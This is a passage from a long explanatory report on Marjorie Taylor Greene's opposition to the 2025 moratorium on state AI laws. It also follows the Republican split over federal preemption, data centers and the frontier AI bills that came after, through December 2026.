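Greene drew a different kind of attention to the clause because she was a Trump loyalist who had voted for the bill and now disowned her vote. Opposition from two senators with long records of criticising technology companies was less surprising. The Washington Examiner later described her as the provision's "most vocal opponent". Democrats also made use of her opposition. At a joint press briefing with Blackburn and the attorneys general of their two states on June 18, Cantwell cited "Even Marjorie Taylor Greene" as an opponent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). In the last week of June, Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large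 technology companies, circulated a list of conservative objections that included Greene's description of the clause as a "poison pill".

The effect of this kind of publicity is hard to judge. It probably helped other Republicans object without seeming disloyal to Trump. But the governors did not mention her in their letter, and the attorneys general had written before she commented on the moratorium.

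### What changed Blackburn's mind?

Because the count depended on Blackburn, Greene mattered in the Senate largely to the extent that she influenced Blackburn. One small piece of evidence suggests she did. Explaining on the floor why she had left the deal, Blackburn regretted that it would not protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and "House members who have expressed" concerns, as quoted in Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Greene was the best known of those House members, but Blackburn did not name her and listed House members last.

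The rest of the evidence points to causes other than Greene. Axios identified Blackburn's main motives as her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long effort to pass online safety laws for children, both of which predate Greene's post. Blackburn also made her deal with Cruz more than three weeks after Greene had threatened to vote against the bill, so the threat had not kept her from accepting a moratorium. The new factor on June 30 was the reaction to the deal. Woolf names Bannon, not Greene, among the people who complained to Blackburn's office, and Axios named Bannon and Davis as the populists whose opposition had weakened Cruz.

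Advocacy groups also claimed some of the credit. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup that pressure from a wide range of organisations, from the Teamsters union to the National Association of Evangelicals, was key. He had an interest in this view because his employer was one of the groups involved.

Greene herself thanked Blackburn. "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now," she wrote after the vote.

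### What was Greene's vote worth in the House?

Greene had no vote in the Senate, but the House had to approve whatever the Senate passed. In May her switch alone would have defeated the bill. The Hill's *Greene says she'll vote no on 'big, beautiful bill'* noted on June 5 that Speaker Johnson could lose few Republican votes, which made her stance "all the more important". MeriTalk reported in early June that several other Republicans were prepared to vote no if the moratorium stayed in. Brett Guthrie, who had introduced it in the House, met "significant pushback" from his own party, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

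Senators and White House officials counting votes in June had good reason to take Greene's opposition seriously. On July 1, according to Newsmax, she wrote that she had told the White House she would not back the bill while it contained the moratorium. The claim is plausible, since she had said the same thing in public for a month. But she did not say when she had done so or whom she had told, and no official seems to have confirmed it. If Cruz reported Trump's words correctly, the president still liked the five-year version on the night of June 30, so any warning from Greene had not turned him against it.

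It is also unclear whether her threat covered that version. She had promised to oppose a ten-year ban, and her July 1 post still described the moratorium that way. She does not seem to have said publicly whether she would oppose a five-year pause that a state could avoid by giving up money.

On July 3 the House approved the Senate's bill, without the moratorium, by 218 votes to 214, according to the Clerk of the House. Greene voted yes. Only two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, voted no, according to Axios' *House passes Trump's "big, beautiful bill" after stamping out GOP rebellion* (2025), and every member voted. BillSponsor's *House Bill 1* lists nine yes votes from Georgia, which had nine Republican representatives.

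If the moratorium had still been in the bill and every other vote that day had stayed the same, Greene would have needed one other Republican to switch with her to defeat the bill. It would have passed by 217 to 215 if she had switched alone, but a second switch would have made the vote 216 to 216, and a tied motion fails in the House.

Given the Freedom Caucus's letter, finding one might not have been difficult, but keeping one would have been harder. Dozens of members threatened to vote against the final bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Johnson persuaded nearly all of them to vote for it.

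## Did Greene's position and the Republican split last after the vote?

Greene returned to the subject within a month of the Senate striking the moratorium. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed several executive orders on AI, including one that sped up federal permits for data centers, the large computing sites that train and run AI models. Greene attacked his plans on X the next day, months before he called her a traitor.

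### An old argument and a new one

On the day of the Senate vote, Greene called the moratorium "a disaster for American workers and states' rights", according to Newsmax. She repeated both complaints in July. Baio's *MTG again lashes out at Trump this time over his AI plan* quotes her warning against "threatening state rights" and "replacing human jobs on mass scale" in the name of competing with China. She said that withholding federal funds from states that regulate AI was "an absolute threat to federalism", and that she had opposed the moratorium for this reason.

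Her new complaint was environmental. Willson (2025), in *Marjorie Taylor Greene blasts Trump over AI environmental impacts*, reports that she criticized the permitting order for ignoring how much water data centers use and was particularly worried about water supplies that cross state lines. That worry is in some tension with her federalism, because rivers shared by several states are a standard reason for federal regulation.

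Greene was again careless about the text when she attributed the funding threat to the executive order. It came from the AI Action Plan, a policy document the White House published the same day. The plan asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding.

Her reaction to that threat suggests she would also have opposed Senator Ted Cruz's version of the moratorium, which similarly tied federal money to states' compliance.

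### The defense bill

Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried again that autumn to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress regards as must-pass. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported on December 2 that the White House supported the effort and that the exact language was still unknown. Leaders were again asking members to accept a ban on state AI laws inside a very large bill on another subject.

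Trump stated his views more openly this time. In a Truth Social post quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), he called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty sets of state rules, so a Republican who opposed preemption was plainly opposing him.

Greene opposed it anyway. In a statement that The Washington Stand also quoted, she said that states had to keep their power to legislate "on AI and anything else". This went further than her position in June, when she had asked Republicans to deal with AI in a separate bill, which left room for some federal law. Taken literally, the new statement would rule out federal preemption on any subject. She may have worded it loosely, but nothing in the statement suggests that her view had softened.

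The attempt failed in early December. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the idea had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. Scalise admitted that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and said leaders were "still looking at other places".

Some of the Republicans who had opposed the moratorium in June opposed this version too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argued that preemption would stop states from acting against deepfake pornography and protecting children online, and that most of the states doing this work were Republican. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also opposed it. The position of Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Arkansas governor who had led the governors' letter in June, is less clear. The Washington Stand lists her as an opponent, but when Adams asked about the ban's return, her office replied that she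 supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration. That reply was much milder than her opposition in June, which suggests that Trump's open support for preemption had made some Republicans more cautious.

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money, which Cruz had also used as leverage. A president cannot override state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a state law already conflicted with the Constitution or with existing federal law. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone, an exemption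 that met part of Hawley's objection.

### What part did AI play in her break with Trump?

On November 21, 2025, after Trump had said he would back a challenger against her, Greene announced in a video that she would resign from the House. Her letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, printed in the Congressional Record's *Resignation from the House of Representatives* (2026), set her departure for 11:59 p.m. on January 5, 2026.

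News reports differ on whether AI contributed to Greene's break with Trump. A Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The data center rebellion is here, and it’s reshaping the political landscape* (2026) attributes the break "in part" to her criticism of Trump's push to build AI infrastructure. An Associated Press report on her resignation, also carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), lists the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, foreign policy and health care as causes, but not AI.

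Greene's own statements suggest that AI played a small role. In the video, transcribed in Rev's *MTG Resigning*, she said she had disagreed with her party and the president in only "a few areas". The five she named were visas for skilled foreign workers, "AI state moratoriums", 50-year mortgages, foreign wars and the Epstein files. She also listed "big tech" among the interests she thought were replacing people like her in Trump's movement.

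Two weeks later she gave a long interview to CBS's *60 Minutes* and did not mention AI. According to the transcript in Rev's *Marjorie Taylor Greene*, she said Trump was "furious" that she had signed a petition to force a House vote on releasing the Epstein files. When the interviewer asked whether Trump now sided with the powerful against his own movement, Greene could have brought up AI companies, but she talked about cryptocurrency donors, Israel and drug makers. AI was one of her real disagreements with Trump, but it does not seem to have ended their alliance.

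Greene objected to the moratorium in June 2025, while she was calling herself one of Trump's most loyal allies, so their later falling-out was not her reason for taking up the issue. She repeated the objection in July and November.

### What she has said since

Greene has been much quieter about state AI laws since she left Congress. On June 22, 2026, she announced that she was also leaving the Republican Party. Walker (2026), in *Marjorie Taylor Greene joins Tucker Carlson in ditching the GOP*, places her among conservatives who think Trump's foreign policy has gone astray, and quotes her as being "DONE with the America LAST Republican Party". The topics listed for her interview with Reason a week later include socialism, tariffs, deportations and elderly members of Congress, but not AI, though she may have mentioned it briefly. No 2026 statement by her about the moratorium, or about the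 preemption bills that followed it, has been found.

Greene kept objecting to data centers. In July 2026 The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* named her as a recruit to the movement on the eve of a national day of protest. Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). HumansFirst coordinated the protests. A former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative anti-tax movement of 2009, co-founded the group.

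Her objection to the moratorium therefore seems to have been a settled view for as long as she had a vote. It is more doubtful that it was ever one of her main concerns, because she has had plenty of chances to raise it since then and has mostly talked about other things.

### A quarrel about more than one bill

The Republican split continued without Greene, and much of it moved from Washington to the places where companies wanted to build data centers. In Sand Springs, Oklahoma, the Post found that many of the residents fighting a proposed data center had voted for Trump three times. One of them, Brian Ingram, said that Trump and the state's Republican governor wanted data centers but would not have to live beside them. DeSantis was promoting an AI "bill of rights" that would protect local governments' power to refuse such projects and would stop utilities from charging residents for them.

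In May 2026, more than 60 MAGA figures asked Trump to have the government test and approve powerful AI models before companies released them. DeSantis came out against preemption again in June. Trump moved the other way over the summer, at least in public. At the end of August he wrote that communities wanting to be rich should "let Data Reign", which drew "rare frustration and confusion from his MAGA followers", according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). In September he called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail against the technology, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

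By then, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon was on the same side as Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*. In the Senate, Hawley had an AI safety bill, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either bill.

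The split outlasted the budget bill, but federalism does not explain all of it. The people who wrote to Trump in May wanted the federal government to decide which models could be sold, which would be a large new federal power. They could easily have sided with Greene in June 2025, because the moratorium offended both people who trusted the states and people who distrusted AI companies. A federal licensing law would please many who distrust AI companies, but might well worry some who trust the states.

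### Preemption with rules attached

The moratorium would have preempted state AI laws without setting any federal rules. Congress can also preempt state laws while setting its own rules, either as a ceiling that states may not go beyond or as a floor that lets them add stricter rules.

In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In exchange, developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to establish public "frontier AI frameworks", according to a news report on ArcaMax.

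The draft was also narrower than the moratorium. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* finds that the draft left in place generally applicable laws and rules on AI products already in use, such as state laws on companion chatbots. The draft could still have overridden three state laws on the developers of the most advanced models.

Greene does not seem to have commented on the draft. Her federalism argument against the moratorium applies to it in full, because the draft would still have moved power from the states to Washington. Her complaint that nobody had seen the promised federal law no longer applies, because the draft included the federal rules. The legal objection that the moratorium bound only states, which Greene never made, would also be much weaker against a law that puts duties on companies.

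Her argument from uncertainty is weaker against a three-year ban than a ten-year one, but it still applies, because nobody can predict AI three years ahead either, and federal rules can go out of date as easily as state ones. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that supports independent checks on AI, made a similar point about a later version of the bill. In a press release on Capitol Releases, he warned against "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place".

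The argument about jobs hardly applies to the draft. A Georgia law against replacing workers with AI would regulate how employers use a finished product, which the draft mostly left to the states. Her objections to data centers probably don't apply much either, because they concern land and water more than the design of models.

Whether the draft was another "gift to Big Tech" depends on how the new federal duties compared with the state laws they would have displaced. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, thought it was a bad trade. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts", he said. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged its preemption sweeping enough to make it harmful on balance. Industry groups also opposed the draft, which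 suggests that it was not simply a gift to them.

### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Over the following months, opponents of preemption pressed for minimum federal standards that states could exceed. In September a coalition asked the Senate for binding safety standards of this kind. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers included Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

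By early December the leading bills were close to that position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. It calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which grew out of her work with Obernolte, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

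Only one of these bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said that they are still talking. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, wrote most of the new texts, so the disappearance of preemption from the bills does not show that Republicans have come to share Greene's view.

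The White House has moved too, further than Trump's language in September would suggest. Hashim and colleagues note that Schiff's approval requirement would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This is close to what the MAGA figures asked Trump for in May, but it is federal control of AI and does not secure the state powers that Greene defended.
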